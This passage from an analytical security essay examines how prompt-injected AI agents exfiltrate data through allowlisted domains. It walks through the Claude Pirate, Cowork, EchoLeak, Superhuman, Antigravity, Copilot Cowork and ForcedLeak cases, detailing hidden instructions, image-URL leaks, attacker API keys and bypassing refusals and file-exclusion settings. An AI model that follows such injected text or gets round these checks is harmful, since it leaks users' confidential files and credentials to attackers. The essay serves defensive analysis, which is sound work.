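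The gap between cheap and expensive models is plausible, but the two averages are less certain than their three decimal places suggest. They come from a companion benchmark with no confidence interval for the difference. Mellafe Zuvic grouped the models by whether they seemed suited to cheap, high-volume use, not by what companies run. Results for individual models ranged from 0 to 100%, so a different selection could have changed both averages considerably.

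They also count attempts rather than breaches. A trial counted as a success if the model issued the unauthorised call or produced a planted dummy value, and the test environment prevented any real secret from leaving. If the contract assistant tried to send a contract to an unlisted host, such a test would count the attack as successful even though the egress proxy would block the transfer. TechRepublic similarly warns that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in a working product.

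### The Silent Egress experiment

Lan and colleagues at eBay measured leaks by running a server that stood in for the attacker's and recorded every request that carried data out of the agent. They counted a run as a leak only if the data reached that server.

Their agent used qwen2.5:7b, a small open model run on their own equipment. The user always sent the same harmless request to summarise a web page. The software automatically fetched the page and placed its title, description and text in the model's context, next to some sensitive data. The researchers had put instructions in the page telling the agent to send this data to their server. Some of the instructions were in metadata, the descriptive fields that software reads but visitors normally don't see.

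Lan and colleagues call this implicit prompt injection, a kind of indirect injection in which hostile text enters through an automatic process, such as link previewing, that the user neither requested nor noticed. The term fits the page's metadata better than its text, because the user had asked the agent to read the text.

Over 480 runs, the probability of a leak was about 0.89. In 95% of the successful attacks, safety checks on the agent's final answer found nothing wrong, because the agent could leak the secret in a tool call and still return an ordinary summary. Splitting the secret across several requests lowered the measured leakage in a single request by 73% and got past simple data-loss-prevention filters, which search outgoing traffic for sensitive content.

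The 0.89 rate doesn't necessarily apply to agents in general, because the model was small, the secret was already in its context, and its standing instructions covered little more than the format for calling tools. But the hostile instructions were simple and undisguised, so getting this result took little skill. The finding about the final answer is more likely to carry over to stronger models, because it depends on which outputs are checked, and an employee who reads only the assistant's summary can't see what its tool calls contained.

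Lan and colleagues found that defences in the prompt offered limited protection and that network controls, including domain allowlists, worked considerably better. That is encouraging for companies with an egress proxy, but the experiment was a favourable case for allowlists because the data went straight to the attacker's own server, which a company would have no reason to allow.

### When the user passes on the hostile text

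An attacker can also get hostile text to the model through the user. In an Anthropic exercise, a colleague received a prompt in a phishing email that looked like a co-worker's request for help. Given that prompt, Claude Code sent out the colleague's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the 96% success rate applies to one well-made attack, not to phishing in general, though it is still far above 0.1%. Much of the training against injection teaches a model to put the user's instructions ahead of text from elsewhere. Here the hostile instructions appeared to come from the user, so the model's training had prepared it to follow them.

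Anthropic says a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. A contractor in a hurry might have, but one who knew what the credentials were for might have asked why an outside address needed them. The model apparently failed to ask this 24 times.

The exercise also exposes a limit to the comparison with SQL. If someone invented a parameterised query for language models, with separate channels for instructions and data, it would prevent indirect injection but not this attack. The phishing prompt would have gone into the instruction channel, and the agent would have followed it.

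It was still a confused-deputy attack, because the sender's text led the agent to use the employee's permissions to access credentials that the sender had no right to read. The sender first had to deceive the employee, who then passed the request to the agent along with the authority to carry it out.

Better resistance to injection does not necessarily help when a harmful request comes from the model's own user, because the model must then refuse the request itself. A model can improve at resisting injection without improving at refusing such requests. In the September 2026 tests, without the finished product's added safeguards, Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on injection. Yet Anthropic also found that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

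Anthropic's staff later shared the working prompt in Slack, the company's internal chat, to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of Anthropic's own agents read Slack. The attack had depended on deceiving an employee, but now an agent might find the prompt in ordinary messages without anyone's help. Anthropic added a canary string, a distinctive piece of text it could search for, to detect whether any agent picked up the prompt.

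### Hostile text outside the laboratory

To estimate its risk, a company needs to know how many attacks its agent will face and how often they succeed. None of the tests above measures how many attacks an agent will face, because the testers supplied the attacks themselves.

Lan and colleagues list several routes by which an attacker's text can reach an agent: manipulated search results, web addresses that differ from a real one by a typo, compromised advertising networks, and comments or other content that visitors post. An attacker may therefore reach an agent through a respectable website without controlling the site. These routes are realistic possibilities, but the list gives no count of the web pages that contain such text.

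Reports of weaknesses in products are stronger evidence that the danger is real, but they don't provide a count of real attacks either. Cross cites EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an indirect injection could extract data without any action by the user. This doesn't establish that criminals used the vulnerability. PromptArmor bases its test attacks on real-world attack chains that its threat researchers discovered, which makes the tests more realistic, but a security company may find a chain before any criminal does.

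Cross also reports an IBM estimate that a breach through prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. Even if this estimate is accurate, it doesn't indicate how many companies will have such a breach.

David C expects the number to grow, based on the history of SQL injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on SQL but before most had protected themselves. Defaults improved after a decade of break-ins. Companies are now adding language models to most kinds of software, and David C fears a similar wave of attacks if they don't plan for prompt injection. The analogy is reasonable, but it supports a forecast and doesn't show that the wave has begun.

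Real cases will be difficult to count. Anthropic notes that when hostile text in a tool's output leads an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised call. To recognise the theft, an investigator needs a record of what the agent read before the call and has to work out which sentence prompted it.

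## Why permission to reach a domain is permission to use its functions

Suppose a hostile email reaches the contract assistant and the model follows it. If the email asks for the contracts to go to the attacker's own server, the egress proxy refuses the connection, because that server is not on the allowlist. But the attacker may not need a server. The case against relying on a domain allowlist has four steps:

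1. The proxy compares the host name in a request with the names on the list.
2. A host usually offers many functions to many customers. The rest of the request determines which function runs and in whose account.
3. An attacker can often open an account on the same host, like any other customer.
4. A request that the proxy permits can therefore deliver data to the attacker.

The conclusion holds for only some hosts. If a host serves only one company, an outsider has no account there in which to receive data. If a host only provides files and doesn't store what it receives, an outsider can't collect data sent there. GitHub, Google and Microsoft are neither kind of host, and all three are on OpenAI's preset list.

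### What a check can examine

A check on outgoing requests can examine the destination host, the account, the operation or the content. A domain allowlist examines only the destination host.

The key or token in a request usually determines the account, meaning the customer account in which the request acts. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes an account check that companies can turn on. The company's network proxy adds a line to every request bound for Claude, listing the organisations whose accounts the company approves. Anthropic refuses requests from any other organisation, including those that use an API key, which identifies a program's account. The proxy must decrypt the traffic to add the line, and it must overwrite any such line already in the request so that a program can't supply its own list.

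The operation is the action requested of the host. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a check on the operation in the web version of Claude Code, where the agent works with git, the standard program for storing and sharing versions of code. The agent's git traffic goes through a proxy that verifies a credential made for this purpose and inspects the git command, for instance to confirm that the agent is sending changes only to its assigned branch. The proxy then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub. An allowlist entry for GitHub would not have limited where the agent could send changes.

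The content is the data itself, which data-loss-prevention filters examine.

### Rehberger's disclosure, October 2025

Claude can write and run code in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers. In October 2025, soon after Anthropic began letting this code make network requests, the security researcher Johann Rehberger looked at which domains the default setting, "Package managers only", allowed. The first entry on the short list was the domain of Anthropic's own API, which other programs use to access Claude.

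*Claude Pirate*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, shows how an attacker can steal data through the API's file upload function. An uploaded file goes into the account whose key came with the request. In Rehberger's demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarise a document. Hidden instructions in the document led Claude to look up the user's last conversation, save it as a file in the sandbox and upload it with the attacker's key, which the document supplied. The conversation therefore ended up in the attacker's account. Each upload could carry up to 30 megabytes, and the attacker could have Claude upload multiple files.

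Uploading a file to Anthropic was an ordinary operation, and the destination was on the allowlist. The only thing wrong was the account, which the network filter did not check.

This differs in one respect from Hardy's compiler, which used its own license to write to a file that the customer had no right to touch. Rehberger's attacker owned the destination account and supplied the key to write to it, but had no right to read the conversation. Claude provided that access. Something like Hardy's hat switch at the moment of upload would not have helped, because the upload already used the attacker's authority.

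Claude's refusals were a bigger obstacle than the network restrictions. The first attempt worked, but Claude then refused for some time, apparently because a readable key in a document looked suspicious. Rehberger eventually found a version that Claude accepted, but he did not publish it.

Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October through HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope because it considered the problem a model safety issue. Rehberger disagreed: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." On 30 October, Anthropic confirmed that such reports were in scope and attributed the closure to a process error. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*, the confirmation came after he had published the attack.

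The label matters because it suggests whether Anthropic should fix the model or the default network settings. Training the model to refuse more often would make the theft rarer, while changing the settings can block the transfer whatever the model does. Rehberger proposed the second remedy in his original post, writing that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. He added that other domains on the default list might allow similar attacks.

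Anthropic's documentation warned that someone could trick Claude into sending data to malicious third parties, and it advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. But a user who read "Package managers only" could easily assume that option was safe.

### PromptArmor's demonstration on Claude Cowork, January 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for office workers who don't program. Cowork handles files in a folder that the user selects. It runs code in a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system. The VM blocked connections to almost all domains, but Anthropic's API was again among the exceptions.

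Two days after the release, PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which demonstrates an attack. Rehberger had already found the weakness in the code sandbox of the Claude chat product, and PromptArmor credits him for it. Some press coverage traces the weakness to Claude Code instead.

In the demonstration, a user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property files and then uploaded a document from the internet. The document looked like a "skill", a file of reusable instructions for Claude, and formatting made its hostile text practically invisible. When the user asked for an analysis of the folder, Cowork uploaded a loan estimate to the attacker's Anthropic account without asking the user for approval at any point. The estimate contained financial figures and parts of social security numbers, and the attacker could then ask Claude questions about it.

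PromptArmor demonstrated the attack on Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model. The researchers also tested Opus 4.5, because it was known to resist injection better, in a different scenario where a developer uploads a malicious integration guide. Opus 4.5 sent customer records out by the same route. Each result is a single demonstration, so they show that the attack was possible on both models but not how often it would have worked.

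Cowork already kept the user's credentials in the computer's own password store and out of the VM, where hostile code could have copied them. Security engineers often recommend this precaution, but it didn't stop the attack because the attacker supplied their own key. Anthropic's advice to developers also focuses on credentials the agent already holds. If those credentials are powerful and work on an allowed domain, developers are advised to make sure the agent can't use that domain to exfiltrate data. The advice is sound, but a developer whose agent holds no such credentials might wrongly conclude that it doesn't apply.

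Anthropic initially relied on users to manage the risk. According to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026), its support page told users to avoid granting access to sensitive local files and to monitor Claude for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. But the launch announcement had shown Cowork reorganising a downloads folder and building a spreadsheet from a user's files. PromptArmor quoted Simon Willison's view that it was unfair to ask non-programmers to take these precautions.

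Willison is right, and programmers would not have done much better. The instruction was invisible in the document. Cowork showed the upload only as a running command, which the user had to expand to read, and by then the file might already have been sent. Even an attentive user would have seen a request to Anthropic, the one company Cowork obviously has to contact, and would have had to notice that the key belonged to someone else.

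Apostol (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic had confirmed by 16 January that it would update the VM to change how Cowork interacted with the API. Rehberger had suggested the account restriction more than eleven weeks earlier.

### Anthropic's account and the fix

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote of the case, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Cowork needs Anthropic's API to function, so the API's domain had to be on the allowlist. The proxy checked the destination and correctly let the request through.

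Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a destination filter. It now suggests thinking of each entry as a "capability grant", because the entry opens every function on that domain to an attacker. For example, permission to contact Anthropic's API had also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account. In security theory, "capability" has a narrower meaning, the authority to use one particular resource. An allowlist entry applies to every request from the sandbox, so it is closer to ambient authority.

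Anthropic's second lesson, that custom software is often the weakest part of a system, fits the case less well. Anthropic names its allowlist proxy as the piece that failed, but the proxy followed its rule. A commercial proxy with decades of testing would have passed the same request if it had used the same list and compared only host names.

Filters sometimes fail to enforce their own rules. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to use domain fronting, which disguises a connection to an unlisted host as a connection to a listed one. Smalley (October 2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reported a network-filtering flaw in Vercel Sandbox, another product for isolating code, that could let agents send data outside the approved network. Vercel had not yet patched it at the time of the report. Vendors can fix such bugs, at least in principle, but a fix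 to enforcement would not have protected Cowork's users, because the rule itself allowed the upload.

Anthropic therefore also limited which account the program's requests can use. A new proxy inside the VM intercepts and reads traffic to Anthropic's API, and passes only requests that carry the session's own token, which has reduced permissions. It rejects every other key, including one that arrives in a hostile document. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere, since the program could use them to reach other hosts indirectly.

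Anthropic's servers could not have applied this rule by themselves, because an upload with a valid key looks the same whether it comes from the key's owner or from somebody else's Cowork session. Refusing the key would also block the owner's legitimate uploads. The decision is easy inside the VM, where every request comes from one user's session and should carry that session's token.

Close identified this problem in access lists, where the request arrives without the information that the decision requires. The Cowork proxy decides before that information is lost. With Anthropic's Tenant Restrictions, the customer's proxy adds the information to the request and Anthropic's servers decide. On a company network that used them, these restrictions should also have stopped the Cowork upload, because the attacker's organisation would not have been on the company's list. They could not have stopped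 Rehberger's version, because that code ran on Anthropic's servers and its traffic never passed through the customer's network.

The fix covers only Anthropic's API, so any other domain on the allowlist still gets only a destination check. The fix also runs in a proxy inside the VM. Anthropic says that two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the VM's operating system and would survive even if the agent took full control of the VM, but a proxy inside the VM may not have that protection.

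Anthropic also designed both the agent and the service, an advantage most companies lack. A company that uses someone else's service can still check which account a request uses, with a proxy that decrypts traffic. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* describes a firewall that can match a request's path, method and headers, and that adds the company's credential outside the sandbox. Vercel is right to separate where a sandbox can connect from what authority the connection receives. But adding the credential outside the sandbox mainly protects it from theft. To prevent a repeat of the Cowork case, the firewall would also have to refuse or replace any credential that the program supplied.

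### An experiment in which the allowlist stopped everything

A result from August 2026 seems to contradict all this. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested several defences against data theft by prompt injection and found that a destination allowlist reduced the attack success rate to zero.

Rahman and Kim put a secret token in their agent's context and told it to send the token only to one trusted host. The agent read a web page that the attacker controlled, then took a single action, either a network request or a reply to the user. The token was fake, and the tools only recorded what the agent tried to do. Rahman and Kim ran each test with a clean page and a hostile one, and counted a success for the attacker only if the agent kept the token in the clean run and leaked it in the hostile run.

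Model refusals were a poor defence. GPT-4o ignored all ten kinds of openly worded attack, but when the page presented the token as a routine part of a technical procedure, it leaked the token in 40% of trials, and in every trial for two of the eight versions. Rahman and Kim then rewrote one of the successful versions in five ways. An attacker who picked one of these at random would succeed 52% of the time, and one who could try three would have about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. The models tested are old or small, so current ones may do much better.

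Checks on content also failed once the attacker adapted. When the attacker used the page to request the token in disguised form, a filter that searched outgoing requests for the token reduced the leak rate only from 56.7% to 50.0%. An improved filter that reversed the expected disguises stopped every leak that used them, but it missed every leak that used a simple cipher its designers had deliberately not covered.

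The allowlist was immune to both kinds of attack because changing the page's wording or the data's form doesn't change the host name. This strength doesn't depend on the model.

But the 0% result follows from how Rahman and Kim defined a leak. A network request counted only if it carried the token to a host other than the trusted one, and the allowlist blocks exactly those requests. They describe the result as 0% "by construction". Their attacker could write a web page and receive data on other hosts, but data sent to an attacker's account on the trusted host would have counted as safe. If Anthropic's API had been the trusted host, they would have counted the Cowork upload as a successful defence.

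So the experiment supports step 1 of the argument but doesn't test steps 2 and 3. It shows that an allowlist forces the attacker to use a listed host. Whether that is enough depends on what the listed hosts offer, which the experiment couldn't measure because it had only one trusted host and no accounts on it. Rahman and Kim limit their claim to cases in which the set of legitimate destinations is closed, and they don't estimate how common those are. When destinations have to stay open, they recommend checks based on provenance, or where data came from. The Cowork case suggests that a company may need provenance checks even when the list is closed, though in that case the origin of the request mattered rather than the origin of the data.

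### The same mistake in web browsers

Web developers tried to build security on lists of trusted domains long before agents existed. Content Security Policy (CSP), for example, limits the damage from cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a hostile script to run inside someone else's web page. The website sends the browser a policy, which often lists the domains the page may load scripts from, and the browser refuses scripts from anywhere else.

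In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues at Google measured how well this worked. They searched an index of roughly 100 billion web pages and found 26,011 distinct policies. They then looked for listed domains with functions an attacker could use to run a script of their choosing.

Of the 15 domains that appeared most often in the lists, 14 had such functions. Of all the policies, 75.81% were open to attack because their lists included unsafe domains. The paper's better-known figure of 94.72% also includes policies with other mistakes, such as a setting that allows scripts written directly into the page. An attacker could use the list to get past even 41.65% of the 2,437 strict policies, which avoided the most obvious mistakes. Weichselbaum and colleagues regard these figures as minimums because they searched automatically for only a few kinds of unsafe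 function.

Most of the unsafe functions worked as intended. One common kind returned data as a script and let the requester choose part of the script's text. This was a convenient way to share data between sites and posed no direct risk to the site that offered it. It became dangerous only when another site put the domain on its allowlist, and the first site might never learn of this. The contract assistant's document service is in a similar position because of its sharing function.

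Longer allowlists were much less safe, because each domain adds all of its functions and a single unsafe function is enough to bypass the policy. Very short lists were fairly safe, but the researchers could bypass 94.8% of policies with 12 hosts, the median length. One policy listed 512 hosts.

Browser makers had already tried a narrower list in a later version of CSP, which let websites approve a particular path on a host instead of the whole host. This failed because many sites have redirectors, pages that send the browser on to another address. If any listed host had a redirector, an attacker could use it to load a script from an unapproved path on a partly approved host. Anyone restricting an agent to certain paths should therefore check what the permitted functions can trigger, as well as which functions the restriction excludes.

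Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed identifying trusted scripts by token instead of by domain. The website would generate an unguessable, single-use token and put it on each script it meant to include, and the browser would run only scripts with that token. An attacker who could insert text into the page would not know the token. Cowork's fix relies on much the same idea, because a request to an allowed domain must now also carry proof that it belongs to the current session.

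Lists remained hard to maintain. In *Complex Security Policy*, Roth, Barron and colleagues used the Internet Archive to track the policies of 10,000 highly ranked domains over time. They found that attackers could bypass even lists that seemed secure, because some entries contained typos or expired domains that anyone could register.

These percentages don't apply to agents, because CSP lists control which code comes in, while an agent's allowlist controls where data can go, and the two depend on different functions of a host. A host that serves unsafe scripts may have no way to send a contract to an outsider. The 94.8% figure is therefore not the probability that OpenAI's preset list will leak data, even though that list is much longer than the median CSP list. The history does show that thousands of website owners, many of them careful, could not judge a domain's functions from its name.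 It also supports the contract assistant's short list.

### Checking the contract assistant's requests

Suppose the company lets the assistant store, convert and edit files, including contracts, in the company's own account at the document service. The assistant may not share files with anyone new, and no customer may see another customer's prices. The table applies each check to four requests that a program in the assistant's sandbox could make to that service.

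| Request | Destination | Account | Operation | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert a customer's price list in the company's account | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Store a contract in a stranger's account | Pass | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
| Share a stored contract with a new outside recipient | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| Add one customer's prices to a file that another customer can already open | Pass | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |

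The allowlist treats all four requests alike. The second is the Cowork case with a different service, and the company could stop it with a proxy that decrypts the traffic and rejects every key except the company's own. The same proxy would let the third request through because that request carries the company's key.

To stop the third request, the company has to decide which of the service's functions the assistant needs. Listing the permitted functions is safer than listing the forbidden ones, because a list of forbidden functions goes out of date whenever the vendor adds a new function. Hardy saw the same weakness in a list of forbidden files.

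The fourth request is the hardest to detect. The assistant uses a permitted function to edit a file in the right account, and such files normally contain prices. A filter that searches for prices would also block ordinary work, and one that searches for a particular customer's prices could miss them in a different format. The check would need a record that these prices came from another customer's contract, and neither the host name nor the text of the request contains that information.

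The package registry is simpler to restrict because the assistant only needs to download from it. The company could permit downloads and block everything else, including package publishing, without knowing whose account a request used or what the request contained.

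## How permitted services forward, store or expose data

A company has to recognise a service's dangerous functions before it can block them. Publishing to a package registry obviously sends data out, but the functions that leaked data in the cases below were harder to spot. One previews links, and another displays messages in a user's own inbox.

### What counts as a channel

An exfiltration channel is any event that the agent can influence and an outsider can observe. Uploading a file is such an event if the outsider owns the account that receives it. Requesting a web page is one if the outsider runs the site, because websites commonly log the address of every request. The agent can also influence an event indirectly, for example by writing a message that makes the recipient's mail program request an image.

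An event can reveal private data to an outsider only if its outcome depends on the data. If the outsider can distinguish *n* possible outcomes, one event carries at most log₂ *n* bits, and *k* such events carry at most *k* log₂ *n*. For example, if an agent can write a web address of 1,000 characters and choose each from 64 possibilities, the address can carry 6,000 bits, since log₂ 64 is 6. That is enough for a long paragraph of a contract. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, but that bit might still help a competitor if it revealed whether a customer was about to cancel.

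If the egress proxy refuses a connection and the outsider sees nothing, there is no exfiltration channel. A permitted call is a channel whenever an outsider can see an effect of it that depends on what the agent did. To know whether an allowlist prevents exfiltration, a company therefore has to find out what outsiders can observe at each listed host.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Long before language model agents existed, Lampson asked in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) how a customer could use someone else's program, which he called a service, without it passing the customer's data to the program's owner. Operating systems could already stop the service from reading anything the customer had not given it, but the service could still leak the data it needed to do its job.

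The agent is the program that needs confining, because a stranger may be directing it through text. The stranger takes the place of the service's owner, and the permitted services correspond to the other programs that the confined program calls.

Lampson collected seven examples of leaks and sorted the channels they used into three kinds:

- **Storage channels** are places where the confined program can write and an unconfined program can read, immediately or later. The program might save the data in its owner's directory, or create a temporary file and give the owner access to it.
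- **Legitimate channels** are outputs that the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill, which the owner has to see. A program could encode data in the amount. Restricting the form of the bill can reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but getting it to zero takes more drastic measures.
- **Covert channels** are effects that nobody intended to carry information at all. A program could vary how heavily it uses the computer, for example, while another program measures the slowdown.

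Security researchers now usually count storage channels as covert too, so the term covers more than it did in 1973.

Lampson's simplest remedy is total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program. This works, but he considered it quite impractical, and an agent without tools would be similarly impractical. His next rule lets the confined program call another program only if that program is also confined or the customer trusts it. Trusting it means believing that it will not leak the data itself or "help any confined program which calls it to do so".

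A company that puts a reputable vendor on its allowlist has probably considered whether the vendor itself would misuse data. The cases below mostly concern whether an attacker can obtain data through the vendor's service. For example, an attacker used a Google service to obtain the private mail of people who used another company's email assistant, though Google itself had no interest in reading that mail.

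For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed masking, in which the caller determines everything the confined program puts into the channel. For example, the caller would calculate the bill from published prices, and the service could refuse the job if it disagreed. Lampson also mentioned a less demanding alternative for callers who can tolerate some leakage, which is to limit how much a covert channel can carry. AI companies now use versions of both ideas when they restrict the links an agent may open.

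### Forwarding: EchoLeak

A permitted service forwards data if it sends some of the data in a request on to another party. For example, the contract assistant's document service might fetch outside images while converting a web page. The request to the document service would pass through the company's egress proxy, but the service's own requests for the images would not.

Forwarding caused the last and most important failure in EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using an employee's mail and files. Researchers at the security company Aim found the vulnerability in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) goes through the checks the attack had to pass.

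An attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential documents. Microsoft had a classifier to detect injected instructions, but it missed the email, which read like an ordinary business request. Microsoft also removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but the filter missed links written in an alternative format.

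The attack then relied on an image. Chat programs display a model's answer as a formatted page, and if the answer contains an image, the reader's browser automatically fetches it from whatever address the model wrote. An agent with no web tool can therefore still cause a web request, and the address can contain private data. To prevent this, Microsoft had set a Content Security Policy that limited the domains from which Copilot's page could load images. For images, such a policy works much like an allowlist for outgoing requests, because fetching an image sends its address to the server.

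The policy blocked the attacker's domain but permitted a Microsoft Teams service with a preview function that fetched any address included in a request. The browser sent Teams a request that included an address on the attacker's server containing the stolen data. Teams fetched that address, and the attacker could read the data in the server's logs. The employee saw at most what looked like a broken image.

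Reddy and Gujral classify this last step as server-side request forgery, although the request went to the internet rather than a private network. The browser could reach only listed domains, but the Teams service could reach the whole internet and used that authority to make a request the attacker had designed. The Teams service was therefore a confused deputy, as Copilot had been before the request reached it.

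Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

It is doubtful that EchoLeak was, as Reddy and Gujral claim, the first known case of a prompt injection causing concrete data exfiltration in a production system. They describe a demonstration that Aim reported privately, and it was not the first of its kind. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Johann Rehberger recalls reporting a no-click data leak to OpenAI in early 2023. He also reported the problem in Bing Chat to Microsoft, which responded in May 2023 with a Content Security Policy that generally blocked images. EchoLeak got past the same type of control that Microsoft had used against such attacks two years earlier.

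Messaging apps can forward data in much the same way, because many fetch a preview when somebody posts a link. PromptArmor's *Threat Intelligence* warns that if an agent posts a link containing private data, fetching the preview can send that data to the linked site before anyone clicks. OpenClaw, an agent that people talk to through messaging apps, is exposed by default on Telegram.

### Storing: Superhuman and Antigravity

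Here, a permitted service stores data if it keeps what it receives where an outsider can read it. This happened when users' files were uploaded to an attacker's Anthropic account. The outsider can collect the data at any time, as the service's owner in Lampson's example could from a file in his own directory.

PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes another case, in an AI email assistant. A user asked for a summary of recent mail, and one of the emails, which the user had not opened, contained hidden instructions. The assistant wrote an image address containing the contents of other emails, and the user's browser requested it. One response could leak the full text of several sensitive emails, or parts of more than 40.

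Superhuman's Content Security Policy permitted images from the Google Docs domain, which also hosts Google Forms. Google Forms lets a form's creator put a ready-made response into a link, and requesting the link submits the response. The emails arrived as an entry in a form the attacker had created, where the attacker could read them.

Willison points out that Google Forms saved data that arrived in a GET request, a kind of request meant for fetching. A company that limits an agent to GET requests assumes that services don't use them to save data, so the limit doesn't stop data from being sent to a form that does. The browser's request for an image was itself an ordinary GET request.

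PromptArmor reported the problem on Friday 5 December 2025, and Superhuman acknowledged it the same day. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on Monday and deployed a first patch on Tuesday. It deployed further patches on 18 December and, after PromptArmor reported additional problems, on 11 January 2026. PromptArmor published its account the next day.

Some of the other leaks didn't rely on Google. Superhuman Mail's web search could open any address, including one on the attacker's domain. Superhuman Go, a related product, leaked financial figures from a user's email by loading a one-pixel image from the attacker's site while the user was reading a page of reviews. A review of the policy's permitted domains would have found the Google problem but missed the web search problem, because the policy did not govern web search.

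Google Antigravity, an editor in which agents write code, restricted its agent's browser to an allowlist. According to PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, published in November 2025, the default list included a site where anyone can create an address and see every request sent to it. Storing data was this site's main purpose, whereas in Superhuman's case it was a side function of a much larger domain. Developers use such sites to test whether their programs send the right requests, which may be why Google included it.

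In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user asked the agent to follow an online guide for connecting two pieces of software. Hidden text in the guide led the agent to collect credentials and code, put them in an address on the logging site, and open that address. The attacker had created the address and could read everything the agent put in it.

In the same demonstration, the agent also bypassed a default Antigravity setting meant to stop it from reading files that a project excludes from version control. The credentials were in such a file. The built-in file reader obeyed the setting, but the terminal did not, so the agent read the file through the terminal instead. Google needed to restrict the agent's authority to read the file, whichever tool it used.

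Google responded to the risk of data exfiltration by warning users when they first opened Antigravity. However, the recommended settings let the agent decide when to ask for a review, and the product encouraged users to run several agents at once in the background. PromptArmor thought it extremely implausible that users would check every action under these conditions, and this seems right. PromptArmor did not report the flaw privately first, because Google had indicated that it already knew of such risks. Willison notes that Google listed data exfiltration through the browser agent among the "known issues" it was working to fix, which made such reports ineligible for a reward.

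Removing the logging site would have closed this channel, but PromptArmor also found three other leaks in Antigravity that did not depend on the browser. Anthropic made a similar fix to Claude Code in 2026, according to *The Read-Only Lie*, a personal blog post by dyb. After a disclosure in June, it removed Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, from Claude Code's list of pre-approved domains.

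### Exposing: Copilot Cowork

A permitted service exposes data if it holds the data for someone entitled to it but also gives an outsider a way to see it. Sharing settings, public links and the way a program displays a message can all expose data this way.

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is an agent that works with an employee's files, mail and Teams messages, using the employee's permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asked for approval before sensitive actions such as sending an email. But PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published in May 2026, found that Cowork sent messages to the employee without asking, and that employees had no setting to change this.

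The exception can expose data to an attacker, although it seems sensible to let an agent send somebody their own data. When the employee opened the message, Teams and Outlook could load outside images. Each image request went to a site the attacker chose, at an address the agent had written, which could contain the employee's data.

Microsoft's file storage can create a download link that works without a login for anyone who has it. The agent obtained such links for the employee's files and put them into the image addresses. When the employee opened the message, the attacker received the links and could download the files.

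Limiting how much data a channel can carry gives a company only partial protection, because a short message can provide access to far more data than it contains. A short download link can lead to an enormous file, and an outsider who receives a password or access key of a few hundred bits may gain access to everything it unlocks.

PromptArmor ran the attack five times, and it succeeded every time. The hostile text took up five lines of an 81-line skill file, which the employee had found online and uploaded. Cowork initially chose automatically between two Claude models, but PromptArmor confirmed that the attack also worked with Opus 4.7 alone. Opus 4.7 searched more thoroughly and leaked more documents.

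This looks very different from the 0.1% success rate that Anthropic reported for single attempts against Opus 4.7 on Gray Swan's benchmark. Five trials are few, but if they were independent, a true success rate of 55% would produce five successes only about one time in 20, and lower rates would do so less often. The tests probably differ in how much reason the model had to follow the attacker's instructions. A skill file exists to give the agent instructions, so training the agent to ignore instructions in outside documents may not help much when a user installs a hostile skill.

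PromptArmor treated the problem as a risk in the system's design rather than a specific bug, and published it to warn users. It reported no fix from Microsoft. Administrators can block downloads for a whole site or for files with a particular sensitivity label, which stops the agent from obtaining the download links. But employees can then view the affected files only in a browser, and can't print them or open them in Word or Excel.

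PromptArmor also warned about scheduled tasks, which run repeatedly without the employee watching. Employees are likely to schedule weekly summaries, and a request for one triggered the attack in the demonstration. The files leak only if the employee opens the resulting message, but people who schedule a summary usually mean to read it.

### When a listed domain changes owner: ForcedLeak

In ForcedLeak, unlike in the earlier cases, the allowlisted domain did not belong to the company that the list was meant to permit.

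Agentforce is a Salesforce product for building agents that work with customer records. Many of its users have a public web form where potential customers can leave their details. Researchers at the security company Noma submitted hostile text through such a form. When an employee asked the agent to deal with the new entry, the agent collected customers' email addresses and wrote them into an image URL.

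Salesforce's Content Security Policy limited where images could come from. One permitted domain had a Salesforce name, but its registration had expired. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025), a repost of Noma's own account, says the researchers bought the domain for $5. They then ran the server at a domain the policy trusted, and the customer data appeared in their logs.

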